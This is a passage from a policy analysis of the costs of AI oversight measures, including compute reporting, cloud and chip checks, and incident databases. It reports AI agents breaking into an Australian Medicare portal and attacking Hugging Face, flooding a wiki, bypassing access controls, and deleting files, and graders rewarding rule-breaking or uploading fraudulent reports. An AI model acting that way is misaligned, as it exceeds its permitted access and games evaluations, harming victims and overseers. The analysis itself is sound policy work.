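| Cloud customer checks | Cloud providers and their customers | Who rents large amounts of compute | Shell companies; splitting a job among providers | Repeal stops the checks, but providers may still hold personal data |
| Chip location checks | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Disconnecting the chip or copying its identity | A software update can end them if they need no special hardware |
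| On-chip usage controls | Chip makers and buyers | Whether a chip has permission to run a job | Tampering, or buying chips without the control | The circuitry lasts as long as the chip |

### Reports from developers

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report large AI projects every quarter. The rule would have covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster of linked machines capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the combined speed of 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in less than 12 days.

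Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security about activities planned for the next six months. It would have 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its red-teaming results, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how those holders protected the weights. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters. The bureau would treat the answers as confidential.

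The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated that they would spend 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each if the rule covered 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each if it covered five. The bureau gave no dollar figure, but at a leading auditor's fee of $290 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1.45 million.

Rinehart reports that three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said the official estimate of 333 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of the payments company Pundi X, suggested that complying could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Over 333 hours, that is about $1,700 to $2,450 an hour, so Wan must have expected far more work or large expenses besides staff time. When Rinehart asked chatbots to estimate the first year's work, ChatGPT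 answered 280 hours and Grok 380, both close to the official figure, while Claude answered 1,140.

The rule looks inexpensive even on the critics' figures. If 15 companies each needed 1,140 hours at $290 an hour, they would spend about $5 million in total, or $12.2 million at Wan's upper figure. Omaar (2024) argued instead, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

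The rule never took effect. It was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department had finalised the rule. It would have given officials information but no new power to stop a training run. It also relied on companies' own reports, although officials could have compared these with records of chip sales and electricity use.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

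A developer that owns no chips can train a model by renting them from a cloud provider. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of all foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. They would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

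The department's estimate in the Federal Register (2024) ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. Most of the gap comes from the number of firms. The low figure assumes 20 providers would have work to do, and the high figure assumes 1,837, based on a count of companies that resell telecommunications services. The department did not know how many of those companies sell cloud computing. The cost per firm also differs, from about $13,500 in the low estimate to $93,500 in the high one.

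Checking one customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. In the high estimate, these checks would cost $71.5 million a year, slightly less than the $72.8 million firms would spend updating their procedures. The department estimated its own cost at $409,200, but the inputs it listed (500 notifications, each taking two officials 10 hours each at $102.30 an hour) come to $1.02 million.

The department lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars. Based on CISA's figures for the cost of cyber incidents, the most expensive version of the rule would break even if it prevented about seven average incidents a year ($25 million each) or about 645 typical ones ($266,000 each).

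A rule aimed only at large training runs could be much narrower. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 28 million hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the customer would pay at least $56 million, which a provider could hardly overlook. If 500 customers a year spent more than $5 million each, and providers investigated each one for 100 hours at the department's $118 an hour, the investigations would cost $5.9 million. Splitting the run among five providers would not hide it, because each would still receive about $11 million, but splitting it among 20 would reduce each provider's share to about $2.8 million, below the $5 million threshold.

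Industry groups criticised the wider proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to users who value the privacy and security of their personal and commercial information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argues that the proposed checks would be ineffective.

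Shell companies give good reason to doubt simple identity checks. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In late 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a newly incorporated Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, and that the company has denied wrongdoing.

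An investigator who spent 20 minutes checking Megaspeed's name, address and registered owner might have found nothing wrong. With more time, the investigator could have asked how a company with no customers and $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 planned to pay for so many chips.

Newer rules make it more important to know who is renting chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) also describes a January rule that allows some chip sales to China. The rule's conditions in the Federal Register require the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised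 remote access. This check costs the US government little, but it relies on a company that earns money by renting out the chips.

### How many chips go missing?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reported that tens of thousands evade US export controls each year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted Nvidia H100 chips at a market in Shenzhen, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some chips into China. According to McGuire, senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but got no clear answer.

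Penalties deter smuggling only if the chance of detection is high enough. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for illegal exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this was twice the value of the goods and the maximum the law allows. If a smuggler's profit were half the value of the goods (an invented figure), a fine of twice their value would outweigh the profit only if the chance of paying it exceeded 25 percent. Such a fine may not deter a smuggler using a shell company, which might have no money left to pay it.

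### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to help verify where advanced chips end up. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed several methods, including on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies, and signals between the chip and a trusted server. A June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would instead have officials study possible methods and their costs before recommending any. The Business Times reports that by 9 December 2026, the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill.

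The signal method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot speed up the signal, but could disconnect the chip, or copy its secret identity key and have another machine answer from the approved location. Officials would therefore have to investigate chips that stop answering, including some that have broken.

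Supporters have some evidence that this is feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that the method's developers have demonstrated it on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, though it already offers customers a tool for monitoring their chips across data centres.

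The official cost estimate leaves out the most important expense, which is the tracking itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That mandate covers only requests for information from companies that do not need an export licence. Exporters of advanced chips already need licences, so the office does not count new licence conditions, such as tracking, as a mandate. The cost of tracking depends on the method, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that greater precision has to be weighed against power use, performance and price.

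### Controls inside the chip

Usage controls would restrict what a chip can do. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence, or it might be unable to join a cluster above a certain size. Such controls could stop a forbidden training run, not just reveal it. But chip makers would have to build in the controls before selling the chips, so the millions of chips already in use would lack them. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate does not cover usage controls.

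Monitoring can create security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Usage controls carry a larger risk, because an attacker who stole the licensing key might be able to shut down data centres. If such an attack would cost $10 billion and had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. Even developer reports would be a valuable target for hackers, because the reports would describe how each company protects its models.

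Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to the U.S. government or that the government can switch off. As an invented example, suppose American chip makers sell $100 billion of AI chips abroad each year and keep half of that as profit. They would lose $500 million in annual profit if location checks drove away 1 percent of those sales, and $2.5 billion if usage controls drove away 5 percent. An analyst should exclude lost sales to smugglers, because the rule is meant to prevent them.

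### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Monitoring can be narrow because few organisations can assemble 100,000 advanced chips. But the size of a training run does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. The executive order behind the 2024 proposal therefore set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If, for illustration, the amount halved every year, a model that takes 116 days to train on 10,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on 1,250 chips three years from now. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would still cover developers at the frontier, but it would miss those that reach today's capabilities later with less compute. Lowering the threshold would cover more companies. If the number rose from 15 to 150,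 the work would increase from 5,000 hours to 50,000, which would cost about $14.5 million at $290 an hour.

Companies can also exploit the way regulators count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes how a developer can use distillation, training a powerful "teacher" model and then using its outputs to train another model cheaply. If the teacher took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the second model 4 × 10²⁵, each would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, although their total would exceed it. The paper cites a real example of narrow accounting: the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training a model that helped teach it.

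Casper and colleagues would count the whole project and require an itemised report that auditors could check. They would also set separate thresholds for compute and spending, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping only one low. They would exclude compute used solely to reduce risks to society, to avoid discouraging safety work. These rules would close some loopholes but add paperwork, and officials would have to decide which work counts as safety.

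### What would hardware controls have to achieve?

The table applies the break-even test to a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The costs of the two hardware measures are based on companies selling 2 million chips a year and spending $50 per chip on location checks or $200 on usage controls. Those figures and the lost profits are invented.

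| Measure | Direct cost a year | Lost profit a year | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports, at Claude's 1,140 hours | $5 million | None assumed | 0.5% |
| Cloud checks, highest official estimate | $172 million | None assumed | 17% |
| Location checks | $102 million | $500 million | 60% |
| Usage controls | $400 million | $2.5 billion | Impossible |

Developer reports justify their cost most easily because they cover few companies and require no new equipment. They would still waste money if dangerous developers did not report or officials could not act on what they learned. The results for hardware depend heavily on lost sales. Without lost sales, location checks would have to remove about 10 percent of the risk to justify their cost, and usage controls 40 percent.

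Location checks can also be judged by the smuggling they prevent. If smugglers take 50,000 chips a year and the checks stop half of them, the $602 million cost is about $24,000 for each chip stopped. If smugglers take only 10,000, the cost per chip rises to about $120,000. Supporters would have to show that keeping a chip from an unauthorised buyer is worth that much to society, given that the buyer might rent computing power or buy another country's chips instead. The missing figure for Megaspeed therefore matters for the cost-benefit case as well as the investigation.

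Usage controls would have to improve on what cheaper monitoring could do. Suppose reports and customer checks reveal 60 percent of dangerous training runs and officials stop half of those, which removes 30 percent of the risk. If usage controls let officials stop 90 percent of the runs they knew about, that would remove 54 percent of the risk. In the table's example, the extra 24 percentage points would be worth $240 million a year, less than the $400 million direct cost. If the annual risk were 1 percent, they would be worth $2.4 billion a year, enough to cover the direct cost but not the lost sales as well.

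## What do incident databases cost, and do they prevent repeat harm?

An incident database records failures that have already happened, whereas audits, red teaming and compute monitoring are meant to reveal dangers before they cause harm. The database makes people safer only if it helps to prevent similar failures elsewhere. For that, someone has to notice and report the incident, an analyst has to recognise a fault that other systems may share, and a warning has to reach people who can fix it.

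The later steps can happen quickly. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government cyber security agency, published a notice linking the case to its earlier guidance on AI agents that find unintended shortcuts. ASD had issued a similar notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such notices help only if readers then restrict what their own agents can do, which is much harder to observe.

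### What is a report worth?

An analyst can estimate the benefit of a warning with a short formula:

benefit = repeat incidents expected × share preventable × average harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in a popular AI agent would cause 40 incidents over a year without a warning. An analyst recognises the pattern after three reports. If victims report every incident, the warning goes out after the third, with 37 still to come. It prevents half of those, and each would have cost $266,000, the typical loss in the US cybersecurity agency's records. The warning therefore avoids losses of 37 × 50% × $266,000, or about $4.9 million.

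The table shows what happens when victims report fewer incidents. It assumes that each incident has the same chance of producing a report.

| Share of incidents reported | Average number before the warning or the end of the year | Average number still to come | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 37 | $4.9 million |
| 40% | 7.5 | 32.5 | $4.3 million |
| 20% | 15 | 25 | $3.3 million |
| 10% | 27 | 13 | $1.8 million |
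| 5% | 36 | 4 | $0.5 million |

A database keeps most of its value even if only 40 percent of incidents are reported, because three reports still arrive early in the year. If only 10 percent are reported, the third report usually arrives after most of the harm has occurred, and there is a 22 percent chance that it does not arrive that year. Raising the reporting rate from 5 to 20 percent is therefore worth much more than raising it from 40 to 100 percent.

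The formula also shows why a database of past harms does little to prevent a catastrophe that happens only once. To help prevent one, the database would have to include earlier near misses that revealed the same fault.

### Do reporters pay only when something happens?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for incident reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They argue that reports can reveal harms that regulators had not thought to look for, an advantage over tests designed for known dangers. Companies may fix faults before they lead to expensive accidents, and government and industry can coordinate their response. Bommasani and colleagues also call reporting a first step towards using data to assess the costs and benefits of regulation. Incident counts could replace some of the invented probabilities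 in calculations like those above.

They also expect reporting to be cheap, since companies "only experience a reporting cost when an adverse event occurs". Government saves money too, because it waits for reports instead of inspecting companies continuously. Companies do pay for paperwork only after an incident, but they must pay for monitoring even when nothing goes wrong, because they can report only what they notice. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that reporters must be equipped to monitor for incidents.

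The next table gives an invented example for one developer. Its AI agents carry out 100 million runs a year, ten of which involve a serious incident. An automated monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000. Staff time costs $100 an hour.

| Expense | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the monitor | 1 cent per run | $1 million |
| Checking false alarms | 10,000 alarms, half an hour each | $500,000 |
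| Writing reports | 8 reports, 20 hours each | $16,000 |

Writing the reports accounts for about 1 percent of the total. If the monitor wrongly flagged one safe run in 1,000, checking those false alarms alone would cost $5 million. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between catching more incidents and overloading staff with alerts. It also cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A company that relied on software alone could miss a large share of its incidents.

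How much of this cost a reporting law adds depends on how much monitoring developers would do without it. Developers have their own reasons to watch their agents, and OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs for misbehaviour. If ten developers like the one in the example would otherwise do none of the monitoring, the law would cost them $15.2 million a year. If they would do 90 percent of it anyway, the law would add only $1.7 million a year.

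Government analysts might cost another $1 million, which would bring the full cost to $16.2 million in the first case and $2.7 million in the second. In the first case, the database would have to catch three or four faults like the one in the earlier example each year to pay for itself. In the second, one such fault a year would be enough if victims reported a fifth of the incidents, but not if they reported a tenth.

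Investigating a report can also cost far more than receiving it. METR's computing bill for the Hugging Face investigation was about $400,000. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, of running its proposed reporting scheme in the billions of dollars over ten years, though that probably includes companies' spending, as CISA's own estimate does. A database for a handful of AI developers should be much cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits of CISA's scheme probably far exceed its costs, but by the earlier break-even calculation, this depends on how large the prevented incidents are.

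### What counts as an incident?

Analysts can find a pattern only if organisations record the same kinds of event, and Sidhu and colleagues found that they record different kinds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harms and "near harm" events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm in its definition of an incident, as does the EU AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". California and New York use a narrow list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

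Databases count incidents just as inconsistently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. One database could record this as a single incident and another as thousands, so a trend calculated from both would be meaningless.

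Sidhu and colleagues also point out that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Including near misses would give analysts earlier warnings, but it would also create more reports to read. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as officials learn what they are missing. This keeps the workload manageable, but it may initially exclude unfamiliar failures, which they consider one of the main reasons to have a database.

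### Should reporting be mandatory?

The cheapest databases need no cooperation from companies. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find and classify press reports. In July 2026, for example, it added the entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), with an AI-generated explanation of why the case qualified. But this kind of monitor cannot include incidents that journalists have not heard about.

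Mandatory rules can reach incidents that companies would prefer to keep quiet. The table compares their deadlines.

| Law | Normal deadline | Urgent or severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition |
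| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

A faster report is worth more when incidents recur quickly. The earlier example had 40 incidents a year, or about one every nine days. If a 72-hour deadline brought the warning 12 days sooner than a 15-day deadline, it would prevent about two-thirds of an additional incident, worth $175,000. But companies know less after three days, so under the European Commission's draft reporting template they would give a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report.

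A reporting deadline also has no effect until someone discovers the incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs finds fewer incidents to report, so a reporting duty without a monitoring duty can give companies a reason not to look. New York's standard of reasonable belief partly addresses this problem, because a company cannot delay its report until it is certain an incident occurred.

Penalties may be too small to overcome a company's reluctance to report incidents. If publicity about an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business (an invented figure), California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were sure to catch every omission. Keeping reports confidential reduces the harm to companies that report honestly, but outsiders then learn less. Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary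 ones from users. Users can reveal harms that the developer cannot see, although officials then have to filter out mistaken complaints.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Aviation addresses people's reluctance to report incidents by making it safer to do so. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so people do not have to send them directly to the agency that regulates them. People who report also receive limited immunity from enforcement. US health agencies collect reports of illness after vaccination, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory.

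They also cite evidence that reporting systems can prevent costly incidents or recalls, but they do not say how many accidents the aviation and vaccine systems have prevented, or at what cost. These systems are therefore more useful for designing an AI database than for estimating how much harm it would prevent.

The comparison with aviation is also imperfect. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about a faulty part stays useful. AI developers replace their models much faster. If companies replaced the agent in the earlier example after three months, it would cause only about ten incidents, and the warning would be worth about $0.9 million instead of $4.9 million. A model's behaviour can also be harder to fix than a faulty part, because the developer may not know which aspect of training caused it.

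Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but the owner of a computer system may not realise that an AI agent has broken in. Competing AI developers may also be less willing than airlines to share what went wrong if the details reveal how they train their models.

Ten reports of an AI agent deleting files mean little unless the analyst also knows how many tasks the agent carried out. Vaccine reports pose a similar problem. If a million people receive a vaccine and an illness normally strikes one person in 100,000 each month, about ten of them will fall ill in the following month even if the vaccine is harmless. Health agencies can allow for this because they know roughly how many people received the vaccine and how common the illness is. With AI agents, usually only the developer knows the number of tasks, and the reports California requires need not include it.

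### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows where time is lost in practice. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

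| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed an address for public tips about security flaws. Services Australia's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

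If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline would have saved 14 days. Neither would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, so better monitoring could have saved more time than any deadline.

An American-style law might not have applied. California's was already in force, but it shares New York's definition of a reportable incident, which generally excludes a loss of control that hurts nobody. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to a state office. Gluck notes that California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or agencies, and New York's may share them with other governmental bodies, but neither law guarantees that a foreign victim will be told about an incident.

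With 26 more days, Services Australia could have fixed the flaw sooner. The extra time might also have helped officials check other systems. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three more government systems were potentially compromised. Suppose criminals had a 1 percent chance each month of finding the same flaw, and a break-in would have cost $25 million, the average in CISA's records. Fixing it 26 days earlier would then have been worth about $217,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the portal held non-sensitive information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that, as of 24 September, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal data.

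Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have searched its logs sooner under a reporting law, or put off searching to avoid triggering the law's deadline. It is also uncertain how quickly the government would have responded. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also concludes that the government had not designed its procedures for novel incidents of this kind. In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

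The review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. This would cover cases like the Medicare breach even when nobody is hurt. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in November for mandatory reporting and a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plans include "significant penalties". To avoid delays on its own side too, the government would need to give companies a contact point staffed around the clock.

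### What voluntary disclosure produces

OpenAI's publications give some idea of what companies will disclose without a legal duty. The company set up a public page after the Hugging Face attack, and by mid-October it listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The incidents dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had not learned about until August or September.

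The reports contain details that could help other developers. In one case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In another case, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. These cases could prompt developers that use AI graders to check whether their own graders reward rule-breaking. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Those are real fixes, but they do not show that any other company made similar changes.

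Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders learn. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that the events closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack in July. The wiki incident may have been the best opportunity to prevent a repeat. If OpenAI understood it before July, a prompt report could have led someone to restrict the agents in time. By contrast, OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach only after most of its other published incidents had happened.

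A company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed, even if it wants to be open. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after the threat had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI. Reports from victims are therefore an important check on reports from developers.

### How to tell whether a database works

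The number of reports is a poor measure of success. Australian organisations reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 in 2023, according to ANAO. The 25 percent rise could mean that breaches became more common, that organisations got better at detecting them, or that more organisations reported them as the law requires. Similarly, OpenAI's 19 published cases do not mean it is more dangerous than a rival that has published none.

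Tracking each known fault after a warning would be more informative. Officials could ask developers whether they had the same fault, whether they fixed it within 30 days and how often it caused another incident. In the worked example, an effective warning would cut the remaining incidents from 37 to about 18. Comparing developers that received the warning early with those that received it later would help separate the warning's effect from improvements they were making anyway.

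## Is it better to act now, wait or run a trial?

Legislators can pass a measure permanently, wait until they know more, or run it for a limited time and then decide. Economists compare these choices by treating them as real options, one of the approaches Gibson and Tang considered for AI rules. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take, expand, revise or drop a course of action later, when more is known.

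### A two-period example

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit programme costs $10 million per period and has a 30 percent chance of being effective. If it is effective, it prevents $30 million of harm per period, and if not, it prevents none. The expected reduction in harm is $9 million per period, $1 million less than the cost.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
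| Commit to both periods | −$1 million | −$1 million | −$2 million |
| Run a one-period trial and continue only if it works | −$1 million | 30% × $20 million = $6 million | $5 million |
| Wait, and the answer arrives anyway | 0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| Wait, and no answer arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is worth $7 million more than the commitment to the same programme. The whole difference comes from the right to stop, which saves $10 million in the 70 percent of cases where the programme fails.

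Waiting is $1 million better than the trial if someone else will provide the answer, and $5 million worse if nobody will. A legislator who is unsure should wait only if the chance that someone else will provide it is above 83 percent (5 divided by 6).

The comparison also depends on how much harm occurs during the wait. If an effective programme would prevent $50 million of harm per period, the trial is worth $17 million and waiting is worth at most $12 million, so it is better to start the trial even if waiting would also show whether the programme works. Lasting damage also favours the trial. If half of the first period's $30 million of harm would continue into the second, the trial is worth $9.5 million and waiting is still worth at most $6 million.

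Unrecoverable start-up costs favour waiting. If training auditors and writing standards cost another $6 million, the trial would lose $1 million. Waiting for a free answer would still be worth $4.2 million, because the government would pay the $6 million only after learning that the programme works.

Environmental economists have long studied this conflict between irreversible damage and irreversible spending. Saphores and Carr analysed investment in reducing a pollutant that accumulates, and found that either kind of irreversibility can outweigh the other when uncertainty is small, but that society should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough. According to an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if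 learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

### Holding regulation in reserve

Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that rushing to help the law catch up with AI risks regulating the wrong things. Regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. A rule passed today gives up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to cover this loss as well as its direct costs.

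He thinks AI would still be subject to existing law during a wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He accepts that an undecided regulator creates uncertainty for companies, which often prefer a clear rule, but he thinks a badly designed state law could be worse than none.

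In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied irreversible projects whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The audit in the earlier example, which cost $1.07 million and produced $1.05 million of benefits, would fall far short. But the rule applies to money the investor cannot get back, so a legislature that can cancel next year's audits does not need nearly as large a margin.

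Rinehart's argument is strongest for rules that prescribe how to build or use AI, because evidence about AI's dangers often emerges without such rules. For example, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came to light before any state required annual audits. But getting evidence about whether a measure works, such as how many serious flaws mandatory audits find, requires trying the measure.

He also argues that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Audits, developer reports and incident databases mostly help detect danger, so this argument supports modest versions of them, preferably federal ones, because he thinks the federal government should handle such risks.

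A demand for more evidence can also be a way to avoid regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that opponents of rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used such demands to delay action. Casper et al. want the first AI rules to help officials identify and study risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would do this. These cases are a good reason to ask what would produce the evidence and by when, though they do not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling.

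### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, would avoid heavy rules for now but start building the government's ability to regulate. They make four assumptions:

- AI might transform society within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them.
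- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to oversee it will take years.

The fourth assumption separates them from Rinehart. Suppose the government in the example cannot run the audit programme in the second period unless it spends $1 million on staff in the first. Waiting is then worth $5 million if the government prepares, but nothing if it doesn't, even if the answer arrives. The long wait before Illinois's audit duty begins somewhat supports the assumption.

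Winter and Bullock would start with published safety information, confidential reports to government and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 already protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits once good reporting rules exist. They would also have the government test models itself, set voluntary security standards for laboratories and hire more technical experts than it currently needs.

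They expect these steps to have a negligible effect on innovation, which seems too optimistic. They say the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting proposal would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months, but the department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year. Their list also includes audits, which can delay a release and expose secrets.

Their view of public spending is harder to accept. They argue that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. This argument has the same weakness as break-even analysis with an enormous assumed loss. It also doesn't help a government choose between more staff at a testing institute and better security for the institute's computers, when the same few experts could work on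 either.

An agency with new powers and staff might use them too early. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails, and admits he cannot promise that it won't. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected officials, and they leave broad emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. In the example, preparation would still be worth $1.5 million even if the agency then ran an ineffective programme half the time.

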